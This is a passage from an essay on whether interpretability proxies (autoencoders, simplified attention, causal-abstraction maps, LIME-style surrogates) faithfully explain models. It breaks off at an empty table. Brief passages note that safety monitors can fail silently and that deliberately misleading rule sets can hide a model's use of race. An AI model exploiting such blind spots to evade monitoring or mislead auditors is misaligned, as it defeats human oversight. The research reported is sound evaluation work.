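$$\text{loss recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{proxy}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after replacing the activations with uninformative ones, such as zeros or averages. Suppose the original loss is 3 and the proxy's is 3.3. If zeros raise the loss to 12, the proxy recovers 97 per cent, but if averages raise it only to 6, the same proxy recovers 90 per cent. A high score may therefore be partly due to a very damaging baseline.

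A sample average can also differ from the true average. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, allow for this with a certificate for sparse autoencoders. They replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, built from its 64 strongest features, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They then ask whether this copy is good enough to put a useful upper limit on the original model's loss. The limit rests on the inequality

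$$R(M) \le R(g) + \varepsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

Here *R*(*M*) is the original model's expected loss, and *R*(*g*) is the loss of a copy that may use only features from a list compiled beforehand. The term ε is the average gap in loss between the original and the copy without that restriction. The probability that a passage needs a feature missing from the list is η, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. Since nobody knows these averages exactly, the certificate uses measurements from *N* passages and adds an allowance for sampling error:

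$$U = \hat R(g) + \hat\varepsilon + \Delta\,\hat\eta + \Delta\left(2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2N}}\right)$$

The original model's expected loss is below *U* with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds only if the passages are independent draws from the same source as the text the claim is about, and the list of features comes from separate text. The loss must also have an upper limit, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal create by mixing the model's predictions half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

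They call a certificate non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss of a uniform guess. On 32-token passages of English web text, all three models they tested met this standard (losses are in bits per token):

| Model | Passages | Original's loss | Copy's loss | Certificate | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 9.18 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 8.34 | 17.97 |
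| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 8.24 | 16.97 |

Of the 8.24 bits for Llama, 6.21 are the copy's own loss and about 0.9 come from the gap between copy and original. Most of the remaining 1.1 is the allowance for sampling error.

Measuring the original model's loss directly gives a tighter upper bound on it, 5.59 bits for Llama on the same number of passages. The certificate is useful as a test of the autoencoder, but the test is very easy to pass. The table uses layer 30 of Llama, where the copy and the original agree on the most likely next token 67 per cent of the time. At layer 20 they agree only 36 per cent of the time, and the autoencoder still passes with enough test passages.

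In Llama's layers 4 to 16, the certificate fails no matter how many passages are used. Reconstruction errors are larger in the early layers, and the rest of the model amplifies them more. In layers 4 and 8, the copy almost never agrees with the original on the next token. The 64-feature rule may be partly responsible, since the researchers applied it whether or not an autoencoder had been trained with it. Results vary much less between layers in GPT-2 Small.

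The list of features also has to cover rare cases. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compiled Llama's list from 0.28 million tokens, about 25 per cent of test passages needed a feature that was not on it. With 2.24 million tokens, this fell to 0.3 per cent. A different kind of text could need other features, and the certificate would not detect this because it assumes that the source stays the same.

### New kinds of input

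Friedman and colleagues tested what happens when the source of the inputs changes. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. After `( [ ] {`, for example, the only correct closing bracket is `}`. They scored only closing brackets at least ten places after their opening brackets, so a network had to track the nesting to do well.

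Each network had two layers, each with one attention head. For every token, an attention head computes two lists of numbers, a key and a query. An earlier token receives more attention the better its key matches the current token's query. The first layer appeared to compute how deeply each bracket was nested. The second used that depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

The researchers simplified the second layer in three ways:

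- **Fewer dimensions:** they used singular value decomposition on keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, then kept only the few largest directions.
- **Clusters:** they replaced each key and query with the nearest k-means centre.
- **One-hot attention:** they gave all the attention to the token with the best-matching key. If the shares were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they became 1, 0 and 0.

One-hot attention needs no data, whereas the other two simplifications depend on the strings used to fit them.

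The original networks were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, and nearly perfect on unseen patterns. On more deeply nested strings they got about 75 per cent right. A copy with four dimensions gave almost the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns but often disagreed with it on unseen ones. A copy made by clustering showed a similar gap. Anyone who judged the network by either copy would have underestimated how well it generalised.

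One-hot attention led to the opposite error. The copy that used it matched the original on both familiar and unseen patterns, but did slightly better on deeper strings. On those strings, the original often gave the most attention to the correct bracket and still failed, apparently because too much attention went to other tokens. One-hot attention ignores those other tokens, so the copy doesn't show this weakness. Matching the original on one kind of new input didn't guarantee a match on another.

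An eight-dimensional copy gives some idea of what the low-dimensional versions lose. On moderately nested strings, when the copy or the original made a mistake, it tended to attend to a bracket two levels too high or too low. Both seem to rely partly on whether the depth is odd or even, which is the same for levels two apart. At depths of 11 and 12, however, the original often succeeded where the copy failed. The copy kept the coarse odd-or-even signal but lost some of the finer detail that the original used to generalise.

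Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on a more practical task, predicting the next character of computer code. They trained four-layer transformers on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and looked only at characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models agreed with the original more often on Java than on the other languages. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code help predict the brackets.

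The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. One head mattered far more than the others for repeated names. Reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 left agreement at 75 per cent on Java and as low as 61 per cent on an unseen language. The original head behaved like an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. This works with names the model has never seen, but the head has to match them precisely, and the simplified version was apparently too coarse to do so.

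Friedman and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The data used to find the directions or clusters may lack something that the new inputs contain, in which case adding such inputs should help. Or the relevant feature may be present but account for little variance, as the hard feature did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, so more data might not be enough. Neither explanation applies to one-hot attention, which is not fitted to data. That simplification happens to suit the task better than the original network does.

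Neuroscientists had a similar problem in early studies of the retina, which used simple bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so more tests with stationary grids could not have revealed what those cells do.

The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could make the gaps larger, or errors in different parts could partly cancel out.

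Evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion, although it concerns other tools. The sparse autoencoder probes, for example, often did worse than ordinary ones on unfamiliar texts. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors, directions that people add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, often lose their effect on tasks related to the one they came from. They also warn that such failures are silent, because a monitor that has stopped recognising a dangerous activation looks the same as one that has no dangerous activation to detect.

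### Interchange interventions

Suppose a network adds three single-digit numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It might first compute *a* + *b* and then add *c*, or first compute *b* + *c* and then add *a*.

An interchange intervention can separate these hypotheses, which agree on every output. The researcher runs the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, say (4, 5, 7). They then take the part of the activations that supposedly holds the intermediate result and copy it from the source run into the base run. The hypotheses predict different outputs:

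| Hypothesis | Intermediate result copied from the source | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* first | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *b* + *c* first | 5 + 7 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

Suppose the network's middle layer has two activations, *p* = *a* + *b* + *c* and *q* = *a* + *b* − *c*, and the output is *p*. The base input gives *p* = 6 and *q* = 0, and the source input gives *p* = 16 and *q* = 2. Copying *p* alone changes the output to 16, and copying *q* alone leaves it at 6, so neither hypothesis fits a single activation. But the layer contains *a* + *b*, spread over both activations, because (*p* + *q*)/2 = *a* + *b* and (*p* − *q*)/2 = *c*. Setting (*p* + *q*)/2 to its source value of 9 and keeping (*p* − *q*)/2 at its base value of 3 gives *p* = 12, as the first hypothesis predicts.

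The second hypothesis can't pass the test in this network. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce identical activations, so the same intervention must give the same output for both. If the network computed *b* + *c* first, the intervention would give outputs of 13 and 14.

Causal abstraction is the general version of this idea. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping links their states so that matching interventions have matching effects. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a way to look for such mappings in neural networks. A reversible function φ, the alignment map, converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of these to the algorithm's variable. An interchange intervention then produces the activations

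$$h_{\text{new}} = \varphi^{-1}\bigl(\text{variable from } \varphi(h_{\text{source}}),\; \text{the rest from } \varphi(h_{\text{base}})\bigr)$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which, after the intervention, the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Researchers train φ to maximize this accuracy, then measure it on new pairs. They usually restrict φ to linear maps, as in the example with *p* and *q*.

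The same test can be used on a proxy by treating its features as the algorithm's variables. It is stricter than comparing outputs, because the proxy must also predict what the model does in an internal state that no single input would produce.

### When the mapping does the work

The restriction to linear maps matters a great deal. The network in the example could have a third activation that gives every input its own serial number, in scrambled order, and has no effect on the output. A linear map still couldn't extract *b* + *c*, but an unrestricted map could use the serial number to look up the entire input. It could then store *b* + *c* in one coordinate and the serial number in another. When an intervention replaces *b* + *c* with 12, the map looks up *a*, which is 1, adds it to 12, and sets *p* to 13. The hypothesis that the network adds *b* and *c* first now passes for every pair, but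 only because the map does the addition.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is possible for practically any network. Under their assumptions, some alignment map gives any algorithm for the task an accuracy of 100 per cent. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can;
- each layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
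- at each layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

None of these conditions is very restrictive. The researchers show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second one, if we ignore computer rounding.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map by training on a limited number of examples. To test this, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as alignment maps. In one task, a small network received two pairs of number lists and had to determine whether the pairs were both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the accuracy of an algorithm that checks each pair separately dropped sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the information had moved or changed form. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was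 close to perfect in all three layers. With the most powerful map, it was over 80 per cent even for an untrained version of the network.

They then tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Ann and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then chooses the other name. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned to give the right name. Yet the researchers could align the algorithm with the smaller models too, and the alignment was perfect at every size when the weights were random. Because random networks pass this test, passing it can't show that a trained network has learned the algorithm.

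These maps worked on new pairs of sentences, so they had not just memorised the training pairs. But accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing. The maps had apparently learned something about the particular names rather than a general way to read sentence structure from the activations.

Restricting φ to linear maps avoids the theorem, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly. A linear map may miss a variable that is stored nonlinearly, but allowing any map makes the test uninformative. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no general solution. They suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe the features are linear, and otherwise trading off the map's accuracy against its complexity.

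### Controls

The random Pythia models were a control, like the randomised classifiers that revealed flaws in some saliency maps and the random networks that yielded describable autoencoder features. For the 410-million-parameter model, a nonlinear map with eight layers was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, even before the model had learned anything, while a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. The linear result is therefore more informative about what the model had learned, but it isn't conclusive, because the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model and so may have learned part of the task itself.

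Researchers who use probes faced this problem earlier. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which each word gets a random label and a probe of the same design has to learn the labels. If a probe reaches 95 per cent accuracy on parts of speech and 90 per cent on random labels, most of its success could come from memorising words. A simpler probe with scores of 93 and 60 per cent would be better evidence that the activations make parts of speech easy to read. Later researchers adapted control tasks to causal abstraction.

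The right control depends on the claim. When a circuit is said to be necessary for a behaviour because removing it causes errors, Barez and colleagues recommend also removing equally large random sets of components, since almost any large removal may cause errors. A claim that a circuit is sufficient also needs a comparison with random circuits of equal size. Showing that the circuit is specific to one behaviour also requires checking its effect on others.

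To test whether the autoencoder's particular features mattered, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the number and strengths of the active features but shuffled which feature received each strength. The gap in loss grew substantially in all three models, so sparse activity alone doesn't account for the copy's success. But as they point out, a dictionary of uninterpretable features could fail in the same way when shuffled. The test therefore doesn't show that the features correspond to human concepts.

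### Whether faithfulness is more than prediction

If a proxy predicts the model's outputs on every kind of input people care about, its steps may not need to match the model's. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal deliberately limit their claim to predictive faithfulness, which is reasonable for someone who only wants to forecast outputs.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, require more. They treat an explanation as a program whose steps line up with the network's components, along with functions that translate activations into the program's values and back. The program has to pass four checks, each with an error rate below a chosen limit:

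| | One component at a time | Everything from the input up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values | The program's step gives the value read from the network's next activations | The program gives that value when it runs from the start |
| Final output | Replacing one network component with the program's step leaves the output unchanged | Replacing all the components so far leaves the output unchanged |

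The cumulative checks are necessary because small errors can add up. If each of 10 components is wrong for 2 per cent of inputs, the program could be wrong for up to 20 per cent. With 50 such components, it could be wrong for every input, so the individual checks guarantee nothing about the whole program. Palumbo and colleagues note that the well-known analysis of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues tested components separately but not cumulatively.

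The checks were applied to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and five variables can be true. The proposed explanation is that the first layers read the clauses and the later ones try different combinations of truth values. The checks compare the explanation's verdicts with the network's, which may be all a conventional test does, and also test whether the network has represented the clauses by the point where the explanation uses them.

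Palumbo and colleagues criticise interchange intervention accuracy for comparing final outputs without directly checking the intermediate values. But their own checks let the researcher choose the translating functions, so the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified seems to apply here too. If a layer retains the whole input, a powerful enough function could compute the expected intermediate value itself. Researchers who check more steps therefore still need to limit the translating functions or test them on new kinds of input.

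The two views are close, because an intervention in the middle of a network is a new input for all the later layers. A claim about mechanism is therefore also a set of predictions about how the model responds to changes in its internal states, as well as to prompts. The predictions about internal states need to be right if someone wants to edit the model, remove a circuit or monitor an intermediate feature. They matter less to someone who will only send the model prompts, though a correct mechanism may still help predict which untested prompts will cause trouble. In the bracket experiment, a researcher who noticed that the original model spread its attention too widely on deep strings would have had reason not to trust one-hot attention there.

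I would therefore treat faithfulness as more than correct prediction on new prompts, but not as a property that goes beyond all possible predictions.

 

A claim that a proxy is faithful therefore has to state the inputs, the interventions and the kind of mapping for which it holds. Even then, more than one explanation can pass every test run so far. Barez and colleagues describe an example from small networks trained on group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues worked out an algorithm that seemed to explain these networks. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts left out part of the computation.

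## Whether a false model can still explain

A proxy leaves out or distorts part of the target model no matter how many tests it passes, since otherwise it would be a copy. It is therefore partly false, and computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether something partly false can explain a model.

### Rudin's argument against proxies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made one of the best-known cases against it. Her argument has three main premises:

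1. If a proxy always agreed with the target model, nobody would need the target model.
2. If a proxy doesn't always agree, some of its explanations are wrong, and people can't trust either the explanations or the model.
3. For most high-stakes decisions, a model that people can read directly can be about as accurate as one they can't.

She concludes that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones.

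The first premise is reasonable for a proxy that covers every input, but many proxies cover only one case. A decision tree that is 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have over a million endings, so nobody can read the whole tree. The 20 answers that led to one applicant's refusal are still an exact account of how the tree reached that decision, but they can't replace the tree. Rudin accepts that a large logical model can have small explanations. Similarly, a ReLU network is exactly linear in a small region around almost any input, so a linear function can match it perfectly there and be useless for other applicants.

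Rudin supports the second premise with the example of a proxy that agrees with the target model 90 per cent of the time and is therefore wrong 10 per cent of the time. But a bank that has run both models on 1,000 applicants can see which 100 they disagree about and withhold the proxy's explanation in those cases. A bad explanation also doesn't make the model itself untrustworthy, because the bank can test the model's accuracy without explaining it.

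More seriously, the proxy may give the right output for the wrong reason in the 900 cases where the models agree. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores and concluded that the scores depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race, except through its correlation with those two features. If scores fall along a curve as people get older, a straight line will be wrong by different amounts at different ages. If one racial group is also younger on average, the linear model can partly correct those errors by putting a weight on race, even if COMPAS has no information about race.

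This shows that an accurate proxy can use a feature that the model doesn't. Rudin suggests calling such proxies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. COMPAS may still be unfair, since a tool can disadvantage a group through other features.

### Whether a readable model can do the job

The third premise is about accuracy, and the evidence for it varies by field. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules, produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors.

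COMPAS is a weak test of the premise, though. Its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that it would otherwise be readable. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez describes a better test by Jongbin Jung and colleagues, who used 165,000 cases in which judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. A checklist that used only age and previous failures to appear in court did as well as random forests (combinations of many decision trees) that used 64 features. The method was also competitive in 22 other areas.

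Readable models can also make it easier to improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data helped much more than switching algorithms. A short model also reduces the chance of clerical errors. If clerks have an independent 1 per cent chance of mistyping each entry, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 per cent chance of at least one error, compared with 3 per cent for a form with three.

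These examples use tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. For images, Rudin claims only that some forms of readability are possible without losing accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* points out that readable models can't adequately handle many interesting problems. It also reports Watson and colleagues' argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. If an opaque model misses 50 cancers in every 1,000 and a readable one misses 80, insisting on the readable model would delay 30 more diagnoses.

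That argument depends on the opaque model being as accurate in the clinic as it was in testing. Rudin describes a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. The network could therefore do much worse at a hospital with different equipment. She says that either a readable model or an explanation of the network would have exposed this. If so, even an imperfect proxy can help people find a dangerous fault.

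Readable models may also need explaining. *No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether applicants have savings and approves everyone who does. It then approves anyone else with a high income. For one applicant, the path through the tree is "no savings, high income, approve". Someone could conclude that both facts mattered, but the high income was enough by itself, since the tree would also have approved this applicant if they had savings.

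Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. She also makes a weaker proposal, which would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones would be. The weaker rule makes sense even to someone who doubts the third premise, because the reports would provide the evidence needed to test that premise for each use.

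### What a false gas law explains

Philosophers have mostly questioned the step from "false" to "cannot explain". Scientists deliberately put falsehoods, called idealisations, into their models to make them simpler to use. A standard example is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure *P*, volume *V*, amount *n* and temperature *T* through a constant *R*:

$$PV = nRT$$

The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that take up no space and don't attract one another. No real gas is like this, but the law can still explain why heating a sealed container of gas raises its pressure. The van der Waals equation adds terms for the molecules' size and attraction. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures within about 0.4 per cent of each other. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 25 per cent higher than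 the van der Waals equation does.

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher argued that proxies such as LIME's lines can provide understanding in the same way. According to Sullivan's summary in *SIDEs* (2024), he holds that such methods simplify the model, indicate which features make a difference and focus on one causal pattern. A loan applicant can follow a short weighted sum but not a neural network. A weight of zero means the applicant can ignore that feature, as the ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules. Because LIME's line covers only similar applications, it focuses on small changes, which are often the ones an applicant can make.

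This refutes the general claim that a proxy can't explain a model because it is partly false. But the comparison still has to be justified for each proxy. Physicists can measure when the attraction between molecules is too small to matter, whereas LIME's limit on the number of weights can leave out a feature that matters. Fleisher accepts that many current explanations may be poorly supported, partly because LIME and SHAP often disagree about the same decision. He argues only that the method isn't hopeless in principle.

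He also replies to the worry that we can't know whether a proxy is right about a model we don't understand. Scientists have the same difficulty with evolution or the climate, and they judge their models by how well the models predict. People who study neural networks are better placed, because they can run the target model on almost any input and see what it does.

### Telling an idealisation from a deception

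Sullivan asks what separates a useful idealisation from a misleading one. She contrasts the ideal gas law with a nitrogen pollution model built by the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, RIVM treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. It later removed this simplification because it overstated farms' share of the pollution. Both models contain deliberate falsehoods, but the Dutch one distorted something that made a difference to the question people used it to answer.

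Sullivan sets four conditions for a successful idealisation:

| Condition | What success requires | How LIME does |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The explanation suits its use | Its stated purpose is trust, which may or may not require understanding |
| Practice | There is a good reason to simplify in this way | Picking out the features that matter is a reasonable aim |
| Rules | The proxy passes an experimental test that reflects this aim | It often fails strict tests |
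| Presentation | Users know that the explanation has a limited scope | This depends on how someone presents it |

For the test, she starts from a view of idealisation that she takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, in which a model may distort only what makes no difference. She considers three possible rules. Let *b* be the target model and *e* the proxy. The "map" rule requires the same output for every input:

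$$b(x) = e(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

The "elimination" rule requires that the target model's decision stay the same when someone removes features that the proxy treats as irrelevant. If *X* is the full set of features and *Y* is any set of supposedly irrelevant ones, then

$$b(X - Y) = b(X)$$

The "prob" rule requires only that one of the other rules hold with a probability above some threshold *t*.

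We can apply all three to the earlier film review, "not bad", which the invented classifier scored at 0.9. The classifier gave 0.4 to "not", 0.1 to "bad" and 0.5 to an empty review. We count a review as positive if it scores above 0.5, and we limit LIME to one word. LIME then keeps "not", and its line scores versions with that word at about 0.73 and versions without it at about 0.23.

The map rule fails because the line labels the word "not" alone as positive and the classifier doesn't. The elimination rule also fails, because removing the supposedly irrelevant "bad" changes the classifier's decision from positive to negative. The line and the classifier agree on three of the four versions of the input, so LIME passes the "prob" version of the map rule at a threshold of 0.7 but not 0.8.

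Sullivan cites earlier research in which the best explanation method agreed with the target model only about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. In another experiment, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP failed to show the most important feature. Sullivan concludes that these methods probably distort relevant parts of a model as well as irrelevant ones.

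Sullivan's map rule is too strict, because the ideal gas law would fail it when tested on a half-litre container. The law holds within a range of pressures and temperatures, so a fair test of a proxy must also state a range. The elimination rule is more useful for individual decisions. Sullivan says she knows of no experimental test for it, but language-model researchers have run a similar one. They keep only the words that an explanation marks as important and measure how much the model's prediction changes.

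An explanation can also work for one purpose and fail for another. Suppose a model refuses a loan mainly because of the applicant's age, but would approve it if she repaid £5,000 of debt. Telling her about the debt is good advice, but it doesn't give the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan thinks the lender can legitimately leave that reason out if it makes clear that it is giving advice. The advice also has to work in practice, so it must account for how repaying the debt would affect her savings and other features.

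When no single proxy meets the conditions, Sullivan suggests using several together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. The classifiers that Slack and colleagues designed to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, although those designed to fool SHAP also affected LIME. But nobody has a good rule for combining proxies that disagree, and several explanations at once can confuse people. Sullivan therefore thinks using several proxies may suit engineers who audit models better than ordinary users.

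### Toy models of another model

Páez focuses on proxies that cover the whole target model, such as short decision trees and lists of rules. He compares them to toy models, the simple models that scientists use to give a basic understanding of something complicated. But a toy model usually describes the same thing in the world as a detailed model does, whereas a proxy describes another model.

Páez also argues that surrogates fit neither of the two standard types of idealisation. Scientists make Galilean idealisations because the full calculation is too hard, and they expect to restore the missing details when they have better methods. Restoring every detail to a surrogate would only reproduce the unreadable model. Aristotelian idealisations, which include Strevens's, keep only the factors that make a difference. Páez thinks surrogates can't do this because there are often many equally accurate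 ones that use different features, and nothing determines which is right.

The second argument is weaker than the first. Researchers can test a surrogate's target model by changing one feature at a time and seeing whether the output changes. When many surrogates are equally accurate, accuracy alone can't identify the right features, but experiments on the target might. Páez supports his claim with a passage by Benjamin Letham and colleagues, who fitted their rules directly to medical data instead of to another model. Their rule lists, like Jung's checklists, are closer to the readable models that Rudin recommends than to surrogates.

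His third example is a genuine surrogate, a decision tree that Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest classifying patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the forest, but people correctly answered more questions about high-risk groups with the tree than with a list of rules.

Páez concludes that a surrogate is valuable because it helps people use the target model and work out what it would do in other circumstances. The surrogate has to approximate the target reasonably well, and researchers have to test whether its intended users understand it. He gives the example of a patient who learns from the tree that lower cholesterol and less smoking would change her classification. The tree explains the forest's output well if she can predict that output correctly. But the forest learned correlations, so she can't learn from the tree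 whether the same changes would prevent diabetes.

### A kit for making explanations

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) argue in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that proxies resemble scientific models and are not in themselves the kind of explanation people normally ask for. Someone who asks why a bank refused her usually wants to know why it refused her instead of approving her. She expects a few relevant reasons and the chance to ask more questions. A list of weights leaves her to work out the reasons herself, so they call a proxy a "do it yourself kit".

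Suppose the bank's model gives her a score of 0.46 and approves scores of at least 0.5. A local line gives debt a weight of −0.02 per £1,000. From this she can work out that she would need about £2,000 less debt:

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.46}{0.02} = 2$$

"The bank refused her because her debt was £2,000 too high" is an explanation in the everyday sense. To produce it, she needed the line, the approval threshold and some arithmetic. She also needed to know that the line is reliable for a change of that size. An expert would check by rerunning the model with the lower debt, but an applicant usually can't.

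Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore say that users must know where a proxy is accurate, where it is inaccurate and where its accuracy is unknown. They borrow terms from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who called a model's properties positive analogies if they match the thing it represents, negative analogies if they don't, and neutral analogies if we don't yet know. In the bank's case, the effect of a small change in debt might be a positive analogy and the constant slope a negative one. Whether the model uses race could be a neutral analogy if nobody has tested it.

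This view is compatible with Fleisher's. A physicist gains understanding from the ideal gas law partly because she knows when not to use it. The law would mislead someone who applied it to every gas at every pressure. Similarly, a proxy can explain a model to an engineer who knows its limits but mislead a customer who doesn't.

### Replacement models as model organisms

Biologists also study one thing to learn about another when they experiment on mice or fruit flies to learn about people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares these animals, known as model organisms, with the replacement models used in circuit tracing. In both cases, researchers study a more manageable substitute and rely on its similarity to the real target, which they often question but seldom test. (AI safety researchers also use "model organism" for a model that someone has deliberately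 trained to misbehave, which is a different idea.)

The comparison is useful, but biologists have a reason to expect mice to resemble people, since both inherited many of the same genes and organs from common ancestors. A transcoder resembles a language model's layer only because someone trained it to produce similar outputs, and we have seen that it can do so by skipping a step. Circuit tracers have less need to rely on an untested similarity, though, because they can change features inside the original language model thousands of times, which doctors can't do with patients.

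The paper's main subject is a method that describes activations in English. One model writes a description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activations from it. Researchers judge the description by how accurate the reconstruction is, but a false description can still contain the words that the second model needs. For example, a description might correctly say that an activation responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately", then wrongly say that the model is estimating the reader's social class. That error could leave the reconstruction almost as accurate.

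A falsehood of this kind is not an idealisation, because a reader of the English description doesn't know which part is false and so can't allow for it. Physicists who use the ideal gas law, by contrast, know that it leaves out the attraction between molecules and can check whether this matters.

### What users take proxies to be

If proxies explain only when people know their limits, we need to know how people use them, but researchers often don't check. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a model to give a different answer. Only 36 of the papers included a user study.

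In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used two interpretability tools. One was SHAP, and the other displayed a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers planted problems in an income data set, such as missing ages replaced with the average, and watched 11 data scientists work with it. They also surveyed 197 data scientists. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some made up reasons for suspicious patterns instead of questioning the data. One of the tools showed a readable model directly, so replacing proxies with readable models won't prevent all such mistakes.

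Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested deliberately misleading proxies in the same year. They took a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, and produced sets of rules that closely matched its decisions. Some sets included race and gender, while others replaced them with more acceptable features, such as whether the defendant had failed to appear in court before. They showed the rules to 47 law students and asked whether they would trust the model. The students were nearly ten times as likely to say they would when the rules left out race and gender.

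These students needed to know that the rules could leave out features the model used. Reporting fidelity would not have protected them, because the misleading rules matched the model's decisions closely. Rudin identified the same problem in the COMPAS case, where a proxy could match the model's outputs without matching how it produced them, except that here the proxy hid the use of race instead of suggesting it.

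People can also overestimate how well they understand a proxy. In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues gave people without technical training SHAP explanations of individual decisions and asked them to work out how the model behaved in general. Participants in the two studies, one with 40 people and one with 107 online workers, rated their understanding lower after the researchers had tested it. Asking users to predict the model's output in a few new cases may therefore show them what they have missed.

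In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju asked 306 participants to decide on loan applications with advice from an AI system. Some could consult a dashboard of explanations, and others could ask for explanations in a conversation. The conversational version improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but users of both versions relied on the system too much, and those whose conversations were run by a large language model relied on it even more. Interactive explanations of the kind that Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter recommend can therefore make people too ready to accept a model's advice.

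These studies give good reasons to state a proxy's limits, but they don't measure how much stating them would help. Measuring that would take an experiment that tells some people the limits and not others, then asks both groups about cases inside and outside the proxy's range. The statement would also have to be more specific than a warning that explanations may be inaccurate. For the bank's line, it could read: "This predicts how your score will change if your debt falls by up to £3,000 and nothing else changes. We have not tested larger changes. It does not show whether the model uses your race."

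## Choosing a proxy for the question asked

Even if a bank states a proxy's limits clearly, the proxy may be the wrong one for the question. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world. He also points out that "Why did I get this result?" can be a request for several kinds of information.

Take an invented lending model, a neural network whose score for every applicant happens to follow this formula:

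$$\text{score} = 100 - 100 \times \frac{\text{debt}}{\text{income}} - 10 \times \text{missed payments}$$

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds, and the bank approves scores of at least 60. The bank's staff can run the model but don't know the formula, which lets us check their answers. Five questions about this model need five different proxies:

| Question | Suitable proxy | Inputs it must cover | Test it must pass | What it can't show |
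|---|---|---|---|---|
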